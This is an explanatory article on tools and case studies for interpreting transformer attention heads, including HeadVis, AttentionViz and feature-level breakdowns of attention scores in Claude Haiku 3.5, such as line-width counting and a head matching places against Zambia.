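In the *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) models, which accept a million tokens, some layers compress the keys and values of several tokens into one entry and then select among these entries instead of single tokens. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. Except in a small window of nearby tokens, a bright cell in either kind of layer represents a group of tokens, and the map can't show which of them the model used.

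## Following single heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 across many texts

A pruned map still describes only one text, so a reader who sees a bright link can't tell whether the head usually makes links of that kind. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) follow one attention head through many texts. Their case studies come from the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head that helps the model measure line length also links the two halves of a split year. Another attends strongly to the word "a" because an earlier head has put information about Zambia there.

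### Plotting queries and keys from 200 sentences

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier tool, also looked for patterns across many texts, but it plotted queries and keys instead of weights. It used 200 sentences run through BERT and GPT-2. For each head, it drew a plot of about 10,000 points, one for each token's query and one for its key. Similar vectors appear close together, so a query should lie near the keys it attends to. The user can view the plots for all 144 heads at once or open a single one.

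The number of points is only twice the number of tokens. These sentences contain about 5,000 tokens in total, and a single text of that length would have a map of 25 million cells per head.

Distance on the plot reflects attention only roughly. Before plotting, Yeh and colleagues shifted all of a head's keys by the same amount to bring them closer to the queries. This adds the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the attention weights. After this shift and a rescaling, the average rank correlation between a pair's distance and its attention score was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher scores. But they seem to have measured distance between the full 64-entry vectors, and flattening these to two or three dimensions distorts the distances further. One researcher who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust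 what it showed.

Some shapes in the plots are easy to interpret. In one BERT head where tokens attend to the next token, the points form a spiral ordered by position. The queries and keys overlap when tokens attend to themselves or to other copies of the same word. In many GPT-2 heads, most of the attention goes to the first token, which surprised all the experts who tried the tool. The plots leave out the values, so they can't show whether a head takes any information from the tokens it attends to.

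### What HeadVis displays

HeadVis shows the weights themselves and adds several summaries of each head:

- A plot with one dot per head. The user chooses the axes from a list of metrics, such as the head's layer, the entropy of its weights or its induction score. The induction score is the average weight that a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Example texts, grouped by their highest attention weight. The colour of each token reflects the largest weight it gives to any token, and pointing at it shows where its attention goes. The user can switch the colours to the largest weight each token receives.
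- Lists of the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average.
- Plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.
- A breakdown of single attention scores into the features that produced them.

Colouring each token by its largest weight reduces a map of n² cells to n colours. The maximum hides thinly spread attention, as it does in SAVIS, so this view works best for heads with concentrated attention.

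HeadVis also doesn't need complete maps. The instructions for Anthropic's *headvis* code recommend saving only the largest weights in each row, or those above a threshold, because full tables "blow up file sizes". With 20 weights per row, a text of 2,000 tokens needs 40,000 numbers per head instead of about two million. Because of dispersion, though, those 20 weights may cover less of the attention in a longer text. The program also excludes the first token when finding the largest weights, because a strong sink there would make almost every token look bright.

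The PCA plots use the token pairs for which the head's output is largest. This output depends on both the attention weight and the value, much like weighting attention by the length of the values in BERT. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have several functions. Luger and colleagues use the plots only to suggest hypotheses, because two groups of vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score.

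### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score shows how well a query matches a key but not what they have in common. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find out. They train a separate program to describe each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of features, which are directions that tend to be active in recognisable circumstances, such as when a text mentions Zambia. HeadVis uses a dictionary of ten million features, only a few of which are active at any one position.

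Suppose that the vector at the query position is the sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and that the vector at the key position is the sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. The score is then

Σ aᵢbⱼ (W_Q fᵢ) · (W_K gⱼ) / √d

The sum is over all pairs of features. W_Q and W_K are the tables of learned numbers that turn a vector into a query or a key. The full calculation also includes terms for any part of the vectors that the features don't describe.

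In one of the HeadVis examples, a head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". The largest term pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head seems to match rhymes. It then makes a line break more likely as the next token. With invented numbers, the breakdown might look like this:

| Feature at "gleam" | Line break after an "ee" sound | Any line break |
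|---|---|---|
| "ea" sound at the end of a line | 6 | 1 |
| Word about light | 0 | −0.5 |

The terms add up to 6.5. A line break that doesn't follow a rhyme lacks the feature in the first column of numbers, so it scores 0.5. The line break that scores 6.5 therefore gets e^6, or about 400, times the weight of the other one.

The terms in the last column are the same for both line breaks, so they don't affect how the head divides its attention between them. The breakdown explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find which of those other tokens matter. This limitation is more serious in a long text, where there are thousands of them. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which the features don't describe.

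### Counting characters in a token model

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, a model that reads tokens has to estimate how many characters have appeared since the last break, even though tokens vary in length, averaging about 4.5 characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted most line breaks correctly.

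In one of their prompts, the maximum is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. It gets there roughly as follows:

1. The input vector for each token contains information about the token's length.
2. In the first layer, several heads attend to the last line break while the current token is close to it, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens, and others switch at different points.
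3. The output of each head gives a rough estimate of the count, based on where the head attends and adjusted for unusually long or short tokens. Together, the five main heads in this layer account for 93% of the variation in the count.
4. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, which raises this to 97%.
5. The line-break tokens hold the widths of earlier lines. Further heads compare these widths with the current count and attend to a line break when the count is slightly below the width.
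6. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

On a map, step 2 looks like an attention sink, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as one. But the brightness of the column indicates how long the line is, because the weight on the line break falls as the line gets longer. Hiding the sink to make other patterns visible would therefore hide part of the model's character count. The map of a single head would give only a crude estimate of that count, since the model adds up several heads to get an accurate one.

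Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this count. They edited the part of its internal vectors that represents the count, swapping in the values for a different count, and the model's prediction of the line break changed.

They also studied the counting heads in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to source code. This is useful in those files, but inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. The few with a large effect mostly came from code, and the effect tended to be larger when the string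 attracted more attention from these heads.

### One head that handles lines, years and words

Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. One of the heads they had identified attends from each line break to a previous one and helps compute the width of the line between them. It uses information from the character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues looked at this head in HeadVis, they found that it also does two other things:

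| What the head links | Example |
|---|---|
| Line breaks | From the end of one line to the end of an earlier one |
| Split years | From "776" to "1" in "1776" |
| Split words | From "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" |

The PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs all separated these cases into distinct clusters. Few of the example texts showed any other behavior. Based on the clusters and the token patterns together, Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that this one head has several unrelated functions. For future work, they suggest a stronger test in which researchers would build three heads that each perform one function and check that they reproduce the original when combined.

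A summary of this head could therefore change with the kind of text. In ordinary prose without line breaks, the head would mostly attend to the previous token, so its average attention distance would be about one token. In an email with fixed line widths, some of its links would span a whole line. Someone who had seen only the prose would probably classify it as a local head and miss its role in measuring lines.

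Even after Luger and colleagues had identified what the head does with years, their description was incomplete. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit ending. The breakdown of individual scores paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the ending, which suggested that the head treats all these years alike. They then varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off.

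Neither the maps nor the feature analysis had shown this limit. It would have been hard to notice in the example texts, because a reader looking at strong links would have to realise that recent years were missing. The feature analysis explains one link at a time and doesn't give a rule for when the head will attend.

Another head shows that what look like several functions can also be one. Kamath and colleagues had found that it helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the option the model has marked as correct. But the texts in which the head was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. There, it seemed to identify whatever the model was about to mention again, such as a speaker in a dialogue. The points in its PCA plots formed a single cloud with no clusters.

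Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function and that answering questions is a special case of it. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new ones. Similarly, the names "retrieval heads" and "receiver heads" may describe only part of what those heads do, because researchers identified them with needle tests and maths problems.

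### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

The clearest case of a misleading token comes from a head in the middle layers, where token patterns are generally harder to read. Its lists of top tokens contain mostly places, with some people and teams. In one text, however, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", although nothing about the two words suggests a connection.

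In a text about basketball, Luger and colleagues noticed that the head attended from "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. This suggested that the head attends between things that don't belong together, so they wrote sentences to test this. In one that listed countries, the head attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country listed outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and wrongly described them as all being in the same country. In 98% of these, the head attended from the country's name more to the one foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

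The similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, while for foreign cities it was close to zero. The head therefore lowers the scores of a country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the others.

The text with "Ivory" was about a trip to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues split the score for "a" into pairs of features, the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". They found that an earlier head attends from "a" back to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and writes the same Zambian features at "a". The later head then matched "Ivory" with those features, and the word "a" itself contributed little to the score.

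To test the connection, they replaced Ivory Coast with other places:

| Place | Attention on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Median of 51 other African countries | 0.27 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |

This is good evidence that the weight depends on whether the place matches Zambia, but it doesn't fully explain the 0.87. If w is the weight on "a", the logarithm of w/(1 − w) measures how far the score of "a" is above or below the combined score of the other tokens. It is 1.9 for Ivory Coast, −1.0 for the median country and −2.4 for Zambia. Being a country other than Zambia therefore accounts for only about a third of the difference between Ivory Coast and Zambia, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must account for the rest.

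The experiment also tests the source of the Zambian information less well. Luger and colleagues changed the place that attends to "a", but they don't report removing the earlier head or replacing "chikumbuso". If their account is right, either change should lower the weight on "a".

They don't present this as a full explanation of the head. Some of its example texts aren't about places, and in others all the places are in the same region. The 98% result comes from sentences written for the test, and the head's behaviour in ordinary text is more varied.

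Combining weights into larger units wouldn't solve the problem of the misleading token. If "Ivory" and "a" are in different sentences, SAVIS would give this pair of sentences a score of at least 0.87, although the relevant information came from a third place in the text. Attention rollout follows links through several layers, but it first averages all the heads in each layer, which would dilute a chain that depends on one head per layer. If removing the words "a real laugh" changed the prediction, the reason might be that the model had lost its Zambian information, not that the laugh mattered.

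### Heads that attend over long distances

The chain from "chikumbuso" to "a" to "Ivory" has only two links, and Luger and colleagues could find it because the text had one other obvious reference to Zambia. Longer chains are much harder to find. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are 12³ = 1,728 ways to choose one head from each of three layers. Information can also pass through different tokens along the way, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows far more paths than a short one.

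Luger and colleagues write that heads that often attend over long distances have received less study than others. They would like HeadVis to be adapted to long contexts, for example to show how a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, guides the model's later replies. So far, they have examined only one link at a time. A head might follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B", but examining a single link would not reveal this rule because it depends on competition between tokens.

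Other researchers may have to do such work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms and towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia now offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, where users can search for heads ranked by metrics such as the induction score. However, Anthropic's public release leaves out the function that Luger and colleagues used to find the link from "a" to "chikumbuso", which ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.
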